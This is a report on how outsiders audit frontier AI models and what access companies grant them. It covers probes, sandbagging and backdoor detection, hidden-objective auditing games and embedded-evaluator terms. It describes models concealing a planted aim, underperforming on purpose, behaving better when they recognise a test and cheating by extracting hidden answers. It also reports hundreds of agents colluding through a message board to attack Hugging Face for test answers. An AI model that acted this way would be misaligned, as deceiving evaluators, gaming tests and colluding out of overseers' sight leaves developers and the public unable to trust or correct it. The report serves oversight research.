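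where each *a* is an activation and each *m* is its multiplier. With activations of 3 and 1 and multipliers of 2 and −4, the score is 2. Real probes use thousands of activations, and a score above some threshold counts as a sign of dishonesty. Researchers can also push the activations in a chosen direction and watch how the model's behaviour changes, which they call steering. A more ambitious tool, the sparse autoencoder, is a second network that breaks the activations down into recognisable features, such as flattery or computer code.

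Auditors with access to the weights can retrain a model to help find out why it did badly on a test of dangerous skills. It may lack the skills, or it may be performing below its ability, which researchers call sandbagging. A model that already has the skills may need only a little training to show them, while one that lacks them should need much more. A sudden jump in performance after a few examples is therefore a reason to suspect sandbagging.

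Auditors can also search for backdoors, which are planted behaviours that appear only when the input contains a secret trigger. If the trigger is a sequence of three words from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are 125 trillion possibilities, and an auditor who tried a million a second would need about four years to test them all. An auditor with the weights can calculate how a small change to the input would affect the chance of a suspicious output, and use that to guide the search. This makes finding the trigger more likely but doesn't guarantee it, and the auditor needs some idea of what a suspicious output would look like.

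Finally, access to the weights lets an auditor check that the company released the model it submitted. The auditor can compute a hash of the audited weights, a short code that changes if any number in the file changes, and compare it with the hash of the weights on the company's servers. This works only if the auditor can inspect those servers. A mismatch may have a harmless cause, because companies often compress a model or train it further before launch. Charnock and colleagues warn that a model may change considerably during a 20-day evaluation. If the model changes, the auditor would have to repeat at least some tests on the final version. Brundage and colleagues want every audit to state the conditions under which its findings hold, and they want the findings to lapse when those conditions change.

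### Four teams look for a hidden aim

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, reports the central experiment. They gave a model a secret aim of getting high scores from the automated grader used in training, including by exploiting the grader's mistakes. They first trained the model on made-up documents describing such mistakes. One was that graders prefer recipes with chocolate, and the model began suggesting chocolate where it didn't belong. They then trained the model to exploit some of the mistakes, and it also exploited others that it had seen only in the documents. They also trained it not to admit what it was doing.

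Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its aim. Three had the weights and the training data, and all three found the aim. The fourth could only question the model through an interface, and failed. It may have failed because the model's odd habits seem unrelated to each other unless you know about the grader, and the model wouldn't explain them. The other teams could follow up an odd habit by searching the training data, where the made-up documents explained it.

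The three successful teams had both the weights and the training data, so this result doesn't prove that auditors need the weights, although people sometimes cite it that way. One experiment with four teams also gives little evidence of how often an audit like this would succeed.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *AuditBench*. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery, secret political loyalties and opposition to AI regulation, in an open model made by Meta. They used two methods to plant each behaviour and two to train the model not to confess to it, which produced 56 models. The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses per run. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

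| Tool, in addition to ordinary chat | Needs internal access? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue raw text, with no chat format | No | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's next message | No | 53.2% |
| Starting the model's answer for it | No | 51.6% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

In the three most successful set-ups, a second AI model produced a wide variety of prompts for the agent. Without that help, the same techniques worked no better than ordinary chat. The tools that used internal activity raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but often made results worse on harder ones. Sparse autoencoders added little on any type of model. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that tools which produced good evidence on their own could still fail to help the agent, because it used them too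 little, couldn't separate clues from noise, or drew no conclusion from what it found.

This is the best evidence so far that black-box auditors can do at least as well as those with access to the weights. But a human expert might get more out of the internal tools than a small AI model did. The agent also lacked the training data, which may have mattered most in the experiment with four teams. The successful "black-box" methods also require more than a chat window, since an ordinary user can't remove the chat format or make the model write the user's lines. A company that offers testers only its public product would be denying them the useful tools that took the fewest resources in the study.

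All 56 models had a hidden behavior, so the study couldn't measure how often an auditor would wrongly flag a model without one. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) set out to measure this in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. At the British government's AI Security Institute, a red team prepared five models. Two were sandbagging, and the other three were not but had odd habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives, meant to make them look suspicious. A blue team of three or four people had 160 person-hours to tell them apart by reading transcripts, trying prompts and using probes.

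The blue team caught one of the two sandbagging models but also accused all three innocent ones. Taken literally, those results give an accusation a likelihood ratio of one half, so it would be evidence that a model was innocent, but five models are far too few for a reliable figure. The sandbagging models imitated a weaker model's answers, so their mistakes looked genuine. Probes worked better than reading transcripts and correctly raised suspicion about a sandbagging model, but the double negatives also triggered them.

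The blue team then had another 80 person-hours and permission to retrain the models. Training on a single correct example of a test question restored a sandbagging model's full performance. But some models that weren't sandbagging also improved, and the team still classified only two of the five models correctly, fewer than random guessing would get on average.

This failure matters less than it seems for decisions about whether to release a model, because an auditor can retrain the model and measure how dangerous it is without deciding whether it was sandbagging before. Deciding whether a model was deceiving its testers is much harder. Taylor and colleagues caution that the retraining result may not carry over to models that sandbag to pursue their own aims, because their red team trained the models to underperform unless the prompt contained a password.

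### Models that recognise a test

A model that detects that it is being tested may behave better than it would in normal use. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with the auditing institute AVERI, describes an experiment on OpenAI's o3 model. When researchers deleted passages of the model's reasoning in which it speculated that it was being tested, its rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. In another comparison, inserting such passages reduced the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. An auditor needs to be able to edit the model's reasoning to run these experiments, and ordinary black-box access doesn't allow that.

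A model may recognise that it is being tested without saying so in its written reasoning. When Anthropic examined the internal activity of its Mythos Preview model, it found signs of unspoken awareness 6.5% of the time, compared with 0.8% for stated awareness. An auditor who could read only the text would have missed most of this awareness. Apollo Research concludes that if a company suppresses this awareness inside a model for its own tests, it should let outside evaluators do the same.

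The argument is strong, but the 6.5% depends on the kind of tool that misfired on double negatives in the British experiment. Nobody has an independent record of what a model "really" noticed to check the figure against. Internal readings are best treated as leads to test further, and finding nothing in them isn't much reassurance.

### Why tests of the finished model missed the Hugging Face attack

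The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is a useful check on all these methods because it involved no examination of a finished model. Jackson and Ford (2026) recount in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* that about 1,200 of OpenAI's AI agents, which were supposed to work separately, collaborated through a message board to cheat on a test. About 700 of them took part in the attack, which was an attempt to get the answers.

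Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final checkpoint could not have caught this problem because it arose much earlier in development. More generally, Apollo objects that such tests come too late to catch harm during internal use, leave out controls such as monitoring, and can mislead when the model recognises them.

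A test that begins after an accident can't prevent it, so the point about timing is hard to dispute. Tests of OpenAI's previous models might still have revealed a tendency to cheat. But testers would also have had to imagine hundreds of agents finding a way to communicate, and an evaluator who examines one model at a time could easily miss that. Apollo has an interest in the conclusion because it does embedded work itself.

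Access to the weights wouldn't have solved the problem either. According to Jackson and Ford, OpenAI missed several chances to notice the activity, going back to late May, when an internal team saw an agent using a message board. That information was in the company's records and its employees' memories, so an auditor could have studied every weight without learning whether anyone had seen a warning sign or told a manager.

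The people who investigated afterwards needed a different kind of access. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises studying what the agents had done and why. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers don't expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. If they are right, someone also has to monitor the agents, and auditors have to be able to verify that this happens.

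### Inspecting weights without taking them away

A company can let auditors work with its weights without giving them a copy. The simplest way is an interface that runs the auditor's analysis on the company's computers and returns only the results. An auditor could ask for the activations that a given sentence produces, or submit examples for fine-tuning. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) examine how to protect such remote evaluations, which need safeguards for the evaluators as well as for the company's data.

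Even results can reveal confidential details about a model. Researchers have used word probabilities to work out parts of a closed model's design, and Charnock and colleagues warn that an outsider with enough internal data might be able to reconstruct parts of the model. Hurel and colleagues list seven kinds of security risk from outside access: theft, reconstruction, tampering with the model, getting around its safeguards, accidental leaks, stolen passwords, and access that continues after the evaluation should have ended. Several of these have familiar remedies, such as accounts that expire automatically, permissions that cover only what the auditor needs, and a log of every file opened.

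Auditors can instead work at the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, provides for a secure environment on its premises. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work there for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for behaviours such as deception. Auditors on site can also talk to staff much more easily than they could through a remote interface.

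How well these arrangements work depends on the size of the secret. Suppose a model's weights fill 1,000 gigabytes, and the auditor's computer can send out at most one gigabyte a day. Copying the weights would take almost three years, and someone would probably notice. The same limit protects training data, which is valuable mainly in bulk, but not a training method that an auditor can memorise and explain in two sentences. Apollo Research suggests little beyond non-disclosure agreements for secrets of that kind, though companies could begin with old training runs, whose methods are less sensitive, or with the data from one short stretch of training.

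Auditors also need to keep their test questions secret, because a company that sees them in advance can train its model to answer them, which makes the test worthless. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) argue in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that a workable system has to protect both sides' secrets. One option is a secure enclave, a sealed area of a computer that can run the auditor's test on the company's model without showing either party what the other put in. Charnock and colleagues think such tools still need to become more efficient and easier to run before anyone can rely on them for large models.

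Testing a finished model delays its release, but auditors can examine checkpoints and training records during training. A company that refuses an on-site inspection of its training therefore can't easily blame its launch schedule or the risk that someone will steal the weights. It can still cite trade secrets and staff time, though secrecy is a weaker excuse if it has already shared similar information with other outsiders under a confidentiality agreement.

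## Which AI companies have refused or narrowed outside access, and why

The public record contains almost no cases of an AI company flatly refusing to let an auditor examine its weights. Auditors and companies negotiate in private, companies don't announce the requests they turn down, and an evaluator that complains publicly risks losing its next invitation. Outsiders can document milder restrictions. Some companies invite no outside testers, while others give them little time, limit what they may examine, or keep some control over what testers publish.

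A company may withdraw access over a commercial dispute rather than to avoid an audit. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic briefly gave each other less restricted versions of their models for safety tests. Anthropic later revoked some of OpenAI's access, citing its terms of service, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety test rival models*. OpenAI said the revocation was unrelated to the tests. It was probably a commercial dispute between rivals, so recording it as a refused audit would be misleading.

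### What each developer has allowed

The table combines the Future of Life Institute's evidence from July 2026 with later announcements. It lists published weights separately because outsiders can examine those without an invitation.

| Developer | Invited outside testing | Model weights |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | American and British government institutes, METR, Apollo Research and others; four embedded assessors announced in November 2026 | Closed for its strongest models |
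| Anthropic | British AI Security Institute, Apollo Research and METR; Faculty as first embedded evaluator | Closed |
| Google DeepMind | Three outside firms, whose findings it summarised itself | Closed for its strongest models |
| Meta | Its safety framework promises little outside auditing | Published for its Llama models |
| xAI | Its safety framework promises little outside auditing; it did not answer the 2026 survey | Published for some older models |
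| Mistral | No public mention | Published for many models |
| DeepSeek | No public mention | Published for its main models |
| Alibaba Cloud | No public mention | Published for many models |
| Z.ai | Said it had commissioned none | Published for many models |

As far as the public record shows, the companies in the last four rows invited no outsiders, but anyone with enough computing power can run white-box tests on many of their models. Apollo Research studied Z.ai's GLM-5.3, and Apollo's *Media coverage* page lists an October story about fears that the model could fake safety tests. Outsiders can examine a published model more deeply than most of OpenAI's testers can examine a closed one. But they get the model only after release, when the company can no longer recall it. They also don't get the training data or the company's records, so they could test a GLM model without learning whether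 Z.ai had run any safety tests of its own.

The lack of an invitation to outsiders is more worrying at xAI than at Z.ai, because outsiders can do little with xAI's newest closed models beyond using the product unless the company gives them more access.

OpenAI has a longer record of inviting testers. It says it began supporting independent tests of early checkpoints with GPT-4, and it told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that testers of its o3 model had received early checkpoints as well as the final candidates. But the time it allows has varied a lot. METR had less time with o3 and o4-mini than with the earlier o1, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time*. OpenAI denied that it was compromising on safety. A few months later, METR received GPT-5 four weeks before its release, about the 20 business days that the European code of practice considers appropriate.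 The danger of theft can hardly have changed much between those launches, so OpenAI's release schedule is a likelier explanation for the short test.

Outside testers had only a few days with Claude Sonnet 4.5, but Apollo Research still found evidence that the version it examined sometimes underperformed deliberately and often recognised that it was being tested.

### Evaluators who need approval to publish

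Four companies took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May. Each gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning. Each also shared non-public information about what these models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was. METR wrote a private report for each company, then a public version that included only the non-public details the companies had approved.

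METR designed the exercise to assess companies rather than individual models, and to take place at regular intervals rather than before launches. Companies don't have to delay a product to take part, so they can't easily cite their release schedules as a reason to refuse. They can still object to sharing secrets, although four companies accepted terms that let them approve what became public.

METR (2026) accepted a similar condition when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. OpenAI provided the final checkpoint, a version without the usual safeguards, the model's raw reasoning, and updated answers to the questionnaire from the risk report. In return, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve METR's text.

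METR tried to measure the model's "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depends almost entirely on how METR treats the cheating:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
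|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

METR did not consider any of these figures robust. It concluded that the model was not far beyond its competitors, but based this partly on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied, so outsiders were still relying partly on the company's word.

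METR also found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and disclosed misconduct by the model, because this suggested that OpenAI would notice more dangerous tendencies too. But OpenAI had already missed the first warning signs a month before METR published, and the attack on Hugging Face followed in July. The reassurance held up less well than METR's warning that an ordinary test before release can't establish whether models are learning to evade the company's monitoring, because that takes deep access to internal systems.

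METR and OpenAI had an informal understanding that the review would check only for confidential information, and METR says the review didn't change its conclusions or tone. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information, so METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. If METR's account is accurate, OpenAI didn't misuse that right in this case, but readers can't know how it would have reacted to a much worse result.

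### Promises of employee-like access

In September 2026 Dario Amodei called on the industry to slow down, with embedded evaluators as a first step. He pledged to give these evaluators the same access as an employee, and Sam Altman made a matching promise for OpenAI on 12 September. Amodei also said evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later.

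On 22 September OpenAI said it would let outside groups assess its models during training, but it named no partner and set no terms of access (Constantin, *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*, 2026). The same day it published four areas for outside assessors to examine and seven principles for their work. One principle was that OpenAI should have time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them (Constantin, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, 2026). Security researchers commonly allow such a delay because describing an unrepaired flaw helps attackers. That reason is much weaker for a finding that managers ignored a warning, because attackers could not use it.

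Anthropic chose Faculty, the AI arm of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. According to The Next Web, Anthropic is paying Faculty and acknowledged in the same announcement that evaluation should not work this way. Payment alone doesn't make an evaluator useless, since listed companies also pay their financial auditors. But regulators inspect those auditors, and nobody yet inspects the firms that evaluate AI companies.

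Both companies privately tried to keep significant control over what evaluators could publish. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) cites people familiar with the negotiations, who said the companies feared that embedded staff would take secrets to competitors. The parties discussed having employees watch evaluators work and barring an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

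The fear of leaks is reasonable, but both remedies have drawbacks. Employees may speak less freely if a colleague is watching. Banning evaluators from working with two companies would make the companies harder to compare, because the field has few experienced evaluators and some, such as METR and Apollo Research, have repeatedly worked with both Anthropic and OpenAI.

It is also hard to limit redactions to details that don't matter to an evaluation. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that the information companies most want to protect can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk. For instance, a description of how a company rewards its model during training could help a rival copy the method and also explain why the model deceives people.

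Until at least 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over what outside evaluators published, according to Reuters' sources cited in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish, but that new firms need its approval for their reports while they become familiar with its models. OpenAI denied seeking a veto over entire reports. It said that it normally cuts confidential passages and that evaluators may disclose that it cut a lot.

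Anthropic's distinction makes some sense, since a new evaluator is more likely to misunderstand a result or accidentally reveal a secret. But the right to correct errors and remove secrets would solve both problems without the power to approve the whole report. If Anthropic counts Faculty as a new firm, that power also applies to Faculty, which would be hard to reconcile with Amodei's promise.

### Models withheld from Britain's testers

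The British AI Security Institute usually tests leading models before their release, but it did not get early access to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 or OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which launched on 22 September. This was the second time in a month for Anthropic, according to Kelly (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

Politico reported that the two companies denied an outside inspector access because the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked them not to share the models abroad until American authorities had tested them. A senior American official told Politico that "they're American companies" and that this was the policy for every new frontier model. Neither company answered ITPro's request for confirmation.

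If the account is right, a careful company and a neglectful one would have received the same request and had the same reason to comply, so withholding the models is almost no evidence of either company's attitude to safety. It still matters for safety, because the British institute lost its chance to find problems before the launch. Outsiders could easily confuse a company's attitude to safety with the effect on safety, and the headline did not distinguish them.

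### OpenAI's embedded assessors

On 16 November OpenAI named four organisations that would examine its models from inside the company. Mowshowitz quotes the main terms and considers all four good choices.

| Assessor | What it will examine | What it may use |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Selected models, checkpoints, training data, records of changes during training, flagged behaviour, and staff who can explain them |
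| METR | Misconduct in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that its own tests missed | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | A handful of models, including at least one used only inside the company; selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |
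| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Models' internal activity, through Goodfire's own software |

Reinforcement learning is the part of training that rewards a model for good results, which can also teach it to cheat for the reward. METR may set its own priorities within the chosen training run. Goodfire will work mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings, and Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. Goodfire had reportedly turned down OpenAI's offer to buy it for more than $5 billion, which suggests it values its independence.

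This goes far beyond testing a finished model through a chat window, and no law forced OpenAI to agree to it. OpenAI says the programme meets its commitments under an agreement with the White House, and Mowshowitz finds that plausible. But the programme does not meet Altman's promise of employee-like access, and Transluce wrote in its announcement that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

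The largest gaps concern conversations with staff. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo Research may speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches its team, the team has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). This probably deters employees with complaints, particularly after OpenAI dismissed two researchers in October amid disputes over their dealings with outside safety organisations.

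Apollo Research also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or the team can establish it independently. This rule protects OpenAI from mistaken gossip. But if an engineer said that a manager had dismissed an alert, and no written record existed, OpenAI could decline to confirm the story. Apollo Research could then report only that OpenAI had declined and how this limited its conclusions. Employees would know about warnings like the ones OpenAI reportedly ignored before the attack on Hugging Face, but examining model weights wouldn't reveal them.

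OpenAI may ask Apollo Research to redact confidential information from its two planned reports, including evidence behind the conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, Apollo Research calls its right to explain such limits publicly essential to the deal. The right matters because Grossman's argument about silence works only when people can see that something is missing. If a report states that OpenAI removed the evidence for a claim, readers know which claim to be suspicious of.

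Transluce's six-week pilot has different terms. Transluce accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs, and OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends. Transluce can take disputes to OpenAI's executives or to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive an unredacted version of the findings. But Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The models that attacked Hugging Face had escaped from internal testing, so the public might not see findings about the stage at which OpenAI's worst known incident happened. Outsiders would have to trust the committee to act on those findings.

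OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and there is a process for getting statements about things they learn informally. OpenAI's point about standards is only partly fair. Transluce will document its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard published by the AI Evaluator Forum, and Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) had set out a design in September, but the industry has not agreed on either.

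The first public dispute came within three weeks. In early December Alex Meinke, Apollo Research's head of research, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the assessment's full scope as "one part of one model's training". Apollo had planned to look at training, evaluations and internal use. Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called the statement a "mischaracterization of the initial access" that OpenAI had intended to give. He said the company was disappointed at an attempt to influence its decision while talks continued (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*).

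The two statements don't fully contradict each other. In the remarks Faisal quotes, Chen disputed what OpenAI had first meant to give, but he didn't say that the access was wider than Meinke claimed. OpenAI's announcement had promised Apollo Research "selected" models and checkpoints, which could mean very few, and had described this as first-stage access. Nightingale's researchers nevertheless concluded in a memo that the access offered was less than OpenAI had announced and insufficient to assess the claims Apollo Research was supposed to examine.

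Apollo Research had said before the dispute that the pilot's terms did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Apollo would also benefit commercially and in reputation from wider access. Still, an evaluator that relies on a company's goodwill has reason to keep quiet, so a public complaint in the first weeks of a four-month project deserves some weight.

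The gap between Altman's promise and the signed terms is better evidence than the quarrel because it doesn't depend on whose account of the talks is right. It shows that OpenAI has so far delivered less than it promised, but it's less clear whether it shows neglect. A careful company might also discover, once its lawyers and security staff got involved, that full employee access was hard to arrange in two months. That explanation will be less convincing if the follow-up assessment Transluce plans for early 2027 has the same limits.

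### What the law requires

Most of this access depends on the company's consent. The EU has the strongest powers to demand access. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose AI model to determine whether the company is complying, if documents alone are not enough, or to investigate EU-wide risks. It can appoint independent experts and demand access through an interface or by other technical means, including to source code. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine a company that refuses, up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

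This gives the Commission a right of access, but that right doesn't extend to METR or any other evaluator that asks. Companies that sign the European code of practice and whose models are powerful enough to pose systemic risks agree to have qualified independent evaluators test those models, in addition to testing them internally. The code exempts a company from the independent testing if it can show that the model is about as safe as one already assessed, or if it searched early and found no qualified evaluator.

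Signing the code is voluntary. Meta declined in 2025, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains these duties. Mistral also signed the code, but the Future of Life Institute found no public mention of outside testing at the company. Mistral may have relied on an exception, the chapter may not have applied to its models, or it may have arranged tests without publicising them. Companies outside the code must still meet the Act's requirements, but they can propose another way to do so.

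California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe in their safety frameworks how they use outsiders to assess catastrophic risks, and to disclose how far outside evaluators were involved when they release a new frontier model. It does not require any company to give evaluators access, so a company that used none can comply by saying so. The disclosures are still useful because outsiders can compare companies that might otherwise have said nothing. The annual audits that Illinois will require from 2028 should be much harder to avoid.

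The three main frontier AI proposals before the US Congress would all set up evaluations under a new federal regulator, but none had become law by early December. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, has the strongest access terms because it would place government evaluators inside the companies. Evaluators with a legal right to access would be freer to publish unwelcome results than those who depend on the company to invite them back. OpenAI has argued against publicly led oversight, saying the American government lacks the expertise to evaluate frontier models, and has pointed to outside groups such as Apollo Research instead. The dispute over Apollo Research's access weakens that argument whichever side is right, because it shows that a voluntary arrangement can stall when the parties disagree about its terms.

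### Whether less access goes with worse results

The companies that invite outsiders appear safer, but the evidence is partly circular. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had the three best grades in the July index, which gives credit for outside testing. The grades for current harms are a somewhat fairer comparison because they concern how models behave in use. On current harms, the same three companies scored between B- and C, while the four with no recorded invitations scored between C- and F.

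The difference may be because companies that avoid outsiders are less careful. Funding could also explain it more simply, since the three companies with outside testers are very well funded and can afford both outside testing and better safeguards. Seven companies are too few to tell which explanation is right, and the two groups' results nearly overlap.

OpenAI promised wider outside access after its accident, the attack on Hugging Face, led to demands for scrutiny. It has now announced more embedded assessors than any other company in the table. A researcher who compared access in December with accidents during the year would wrongly conclude that openness was dangerous, because the accident had helped bring about the openness.

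Published findings are also misleading because outsiders find more faults when a company gives them more access. Suppose a careful company's model has four serious faults and a neglectful company's model has ten. If outsiders get deep access to the first model and find half of its faults, but can only use the second company's product and find a tenth, they will report two faults at the careful company and one at the neglectful one. The best-documented examples of models cheating and deliberately underperforming come from OpenAI and Anthropic partly because these companies let METR and Apollo Research look for them. The lack of similar reports about xAI is not evidence that its models behave better.

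A lack of access therefore mostly keeps outsiders from learning how careful a company is. Suppose an outsider puts the chance that a company is neglectful at 30%, and an audit would find a serious problem at 80% of neglectful companies and 20% of careful ones. A bad result would raise the outsider's estimate to 63%, and a clean one would lower it to about 10%. A refusal would raise it only to 39%, using the likelihood ratio of 1.5 from the earlier example, so it is a mild warning that leaves the outsider not knowing which result an audit would have produced.

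The reason for a restriction can change the ratio of 1.5 considerably. The ratio should be close to one for the models withheld from Britain, because a government asked both companies to withhold them. Refusing to share a valuable training method is only slightly suspicious. A company that keeps the power to veto a critical conclusion has a weaker excuse, because it could protect its secrets by removing them from the text. Stan mentions a contract, seen by Reuters, under which some companies already let evaluators publish confidential details without the company's consent, so a veto can't be necessary for every company.

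Better evidence would require a record of what evaluators asked for and did not get. Transluce has promised to publish which requests OpenAI approved or declined during its six-week pilot, and how those decisions affected its conclusions. That would cover only one company, but for every announcement of access so far, outsiders have had to guess how many requests evaluators made.

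## Whether venture funding has made AI companies release faster

Venture funding leaves more written evidence than a refused audit does, because investors put their most important demands into contracts and some of the terms leak. Connecting the funding to a decision about safety is harder. A link between the two is documented if contract terms or the company's own words establish it, alleged if an insider asserts it and the company denies it, and only inferred if outsiders deduce it from timing or incentives.

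### What OpenAI's investors asked for

OpenAI's restructuring is the best-documented case of investors changing an AI company. In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion at a $157 billion valuation. Investors could withdraw their money if the company failed to become an ordinary for-profit, according to Computing's *OpenAI ‘s record funding round comes with strings attached*, which cites The Wall Street Journal. PYMNTS's *Half of OpenAI’s Pending $40 Billion Funding Round Depends on Restructuring* gives a two-year deadline.

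OpenAI gave its reason in a December 2024 blog post, writing that at this scale investors "need conventional equity and less structural bespokeness" (quoted in Fortune, 2024). Investors disliked two unusual features, the cap on their returns and the non-profit's control. Michael Labriola, a lawyer who had advised Stability AI on a funding round, told Transformer that removing the non-profit's control would make OpenAI significantly more valuable to investors (*Is OpenAI being fair to its non-profit?*).

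The next round, in 2025, was for $40 billion at a $300 billion valuation and had a tighter deadline. The Japanese conglomerate SoftBank could cut its contribution from $30 billion to $20 billion if OpenAI hadn't restructured by 31 December, according to a CNBC report carried by NBC Philadelphia. PYMNTS relayed a different account, in which half of the round depended on the restructuring.

OpenAI finished the restructuring two months before the deadline. The investors got the cap removed, but the non-profit kept formal control after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, either of whom could have blocked the plan. How much that control means is debatable, because the boards of the non-profit and the company were almost identical at the time, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. The exception was Zico Kolter, who heads the Safety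 and Security Committee and sits only on the non-profit's board.

Published reports show that investors changed who can profit from OpenAI and how much, but none of the reported terms sets a launch date or limits testing. The claim that these rounds led to faster releases is therefore an inference, though a reasonable one. Investors with uncapped returns gain more from a huge success, and OpenAI also took on large bills. Fortune (2025) reported that, as part of the restructuring, OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of computing services from Microsoft. According to PYMNTS, OpenAI's revenue was $3.7 billion in 2024, and it expected $29.4 billion in 2026. A company that needs to grow eightfold in two years has an obvious reason to launch products quickly, whether its money came from investors or a bank loan.

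### Figure AI's safety plan

The most direct accusation is in a lawsuit against Figure AI, which builds humanoid robots for factories and homes. In September 2025 the company announced a funding round that valued it at $39 billion, 15 times its valuation in early 2024. Its former head of product safety, Robert Gruendel, sued it in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025.

Gruendel alleges that Figure asked him to present a safety plan to two prospective investors, who both then invested. He alleges that the company "gutted" the plan the month the funding round closed, and that he warned its leaders this could look like fraud (Newsio's *Figure AI sued by whistleblower* (2025)). According to Mike Kalil's *‘Skull-Cracking Force’* (2025), a blogger's summary of the complaint, Gruendel blames the chief engineer, Kyle Edelberg, for the cuts. He also claims that a malfunctioning robot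 punched a steel refrigerator and narrowly missed an employee, and that Figure removed one safety feature because an engineer disliked how it looked.

Figure dismissed Gruendel on 2 September 2025. A spokesperson said the reason was "poor performance" and called his allegations falsehoods that the company would discredit in court. Gruendel says he had received a raise and a good review weeks earlier, and that managers told him the reason was a change in business direction. If he can prove that Figure gave two different reasons, it would help his case. Figure's lawyers may point to a LinkedIn post from June 2025 in which he praised the company's "safety-forward approach", although the post was about a battery. By early December 2026, no court had tested any of his claims at trial, according to Modern Robotics' *Leader spotlight* (2026).

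The dates also need checking, because Figure announced the round in mid-September, two weeks after it dismissed Gruendel. His account can be true only if the investors had committed their money before the announcement. Investors often do, but he would have to show that they did in this case.

Even if all of this is true, it doesn't fit the usual complaint about venture capital very well. These investors saw a detailed safety plan and, Gruendel alleges, invested partly because of it, so they would be among the people Figure misled. A second allegation fits better. Kalil reports that, according to Gruendel, Figure's leaders blocked several safety measures because these would have made the robot look less impressive to investors. If so, the founders acted on their own guess about what would raise money, without any investor having to ask, much as Broughman and Wansley's unspoken bargain would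 predict.

Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025) summarises Gruendel's explanation, which is that Figure wanted to get a robot to market quickly. More than a year later, Figure's robots were still not on general sale to households. Brett Adcock, the chief executive, says Figure will sell to consumers only once it has proved its robots safe and reliable.

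Companies without venture investors face similar accusations. Wisk Aero, which Boeing owns, is developing a self-flying air taxi. Briahna O'Neill, a former software manager there, alleges that executives pushed to reduce legally required tests of flight-critical software to meet deadlines, and that Wisk fired her for objecting (OECD's *Whistleblower Sues Boeing's Wisk Over Rushed AI Air Taxi Software Testing* (2026)). If she is right, pressure to meet deadlines can reduce testing even at a company without venture investors.

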